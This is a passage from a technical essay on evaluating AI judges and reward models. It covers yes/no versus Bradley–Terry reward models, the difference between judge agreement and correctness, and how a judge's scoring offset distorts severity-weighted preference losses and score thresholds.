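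The table compares a Bradley–Terry model with two reward models trained on yes/no answers, one about general helpfulness only and the other about many specific qualities. RM-Bench and JudgeBench both test whether a model picks the better of two responses.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes/no, helpfulness only | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Yes/no, specific qualities | 83.6 | 76.3 |

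Most of the gain came from asking about specific qualities, not from the yes/no format. The last model also had an advantage during testing because it was given the quality that mattered for each type of question. When it judged everything by accuracy, its scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9.

These benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt, so they don't show whether a "yes" means the same thing on different prompts. Even with yes/no questions, a strict judge can still require more than a lenient one before calling a response clear, and the HealthBench-Psych judges gave yes/no verdicts on each criterion. Yes/no answers also don't record how serious an error is, so a wrong colour and an invented pedestrian both count as inaccurate.

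### Agreement and correctness

High agreement shows that judges would give similar scores again, but those scores may all be wrong. In the earlier example of the invented dog and the wrongly coloured umbrella, three judges who all miss the dog will agree on a severity of 1 when it should be 4. Adding judges who make the same mistake would not correct the score.

Annotators can also give consistent ratings that don't measure what the developer intended. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean supportive. Asking each of them the same questions again would not reveal the problem, because each would give the same ratings.

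Reliability figures can also understate how closely judges agree, because they depend on how much the responses differ. Lin's judges had a reliability of only 0.466 on the examination questions for which the examiners had published no criteria, yet they disagreed about individual answers no more than they did on questions with detailed rubrics. Their scores for different answers were much closer together, so disagreement made up a larger share of the variation in scores.

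We can test whether scores are correct only on responses whose quality is known independently. Lin included blank answer sheets, which got zero in all 432 gradings, and official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks. This shows that the judges scored very bad and very good answers correctly, but not that they did so for mediocre ones. Tripathi and colleagues' formatting rules make it possible to check scores in the middle of the scale, because a program can count how many rules a response breaks, but few qualities are that easy to verify.

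Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Huang and Zhou estimate that a single reviewer's score of a conference paper has a reliability of 0.33, and that the average score of about four reviewers has a reliability of 0.66. A judge whose scores matched the true quality of every paper would still disagree with such averages fairly often.

### Severity scores, gaps and pairs of ratings

A severity score includes the judge's full offset, which in HSA-DPO can change what the loss rewards. Suppose a response's true severity is 0.8 and a strict judge gives it 1.1. The weight on the dispreferred response is then above 1, so the loss favours making both responses less likely. Methods that weight the whole pair avoid this problem, but a strict judge still changes the relative weights of the pairs. If two pairs have severities of 1 and 2, dividing by the average gives weights of 0.67 and 1.33.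 If the judge adds 1 point to both severities, the weights become 0.8 and 1.2.

One advantage of severity over a general quality rating is that a response without errors should score exactly zero. A developer can test the judge on descriptions known to be correct to see how often it reports errors that aren't there, and on descriptions with deliberate mistakes to see how many it misses.

The main risk with gap scores is that the judge is biased towards the style of one response. This risk is probably low when the preferred response is a light rewrite of the dispreferred one, because the two share most of their wording. It is higher when the responses come from two different models, since a judge who likes the larger model's style will exaggerate the gap in almost every pair. The developer could have the judge also rate a sample of the responses separately and look closely at pairs where the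 two methods disagree. But a tie in the separate ratings doesn't prove that the comparison is wrong, because the ratings may be too coarse to show the difference.

A method that uses the absolute level of the ratings in a pair needs a check on the judge's offset. Diverse Preference Learning, for example, accepts responses that score at least 7. With the errors assumed at the start of this section, a response whose true quality is 8 would score below 7 about 29% of the time. If the judge also rated ten responses of known quality, the developer could estimate the offset to within about 0.3 points and subtract it, which would reduce the error rate to 17%. Also averaging four ratings of the response would reduce it to about 5%, if the judge does not repeat the same mistake each time.

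The reference responses should cover the whole scale, because a judge's offset can differ between good and poor responses, as Gemini's did. Choosing only responses that raters agree on can make this difficult. Huang and Zhou gave their judge example papers with known scores, choosing only papers on which all the reviewers had agreed. None of these papers scored above 8, and the judge's ratings became even more inflated, at 2.51 points too high.
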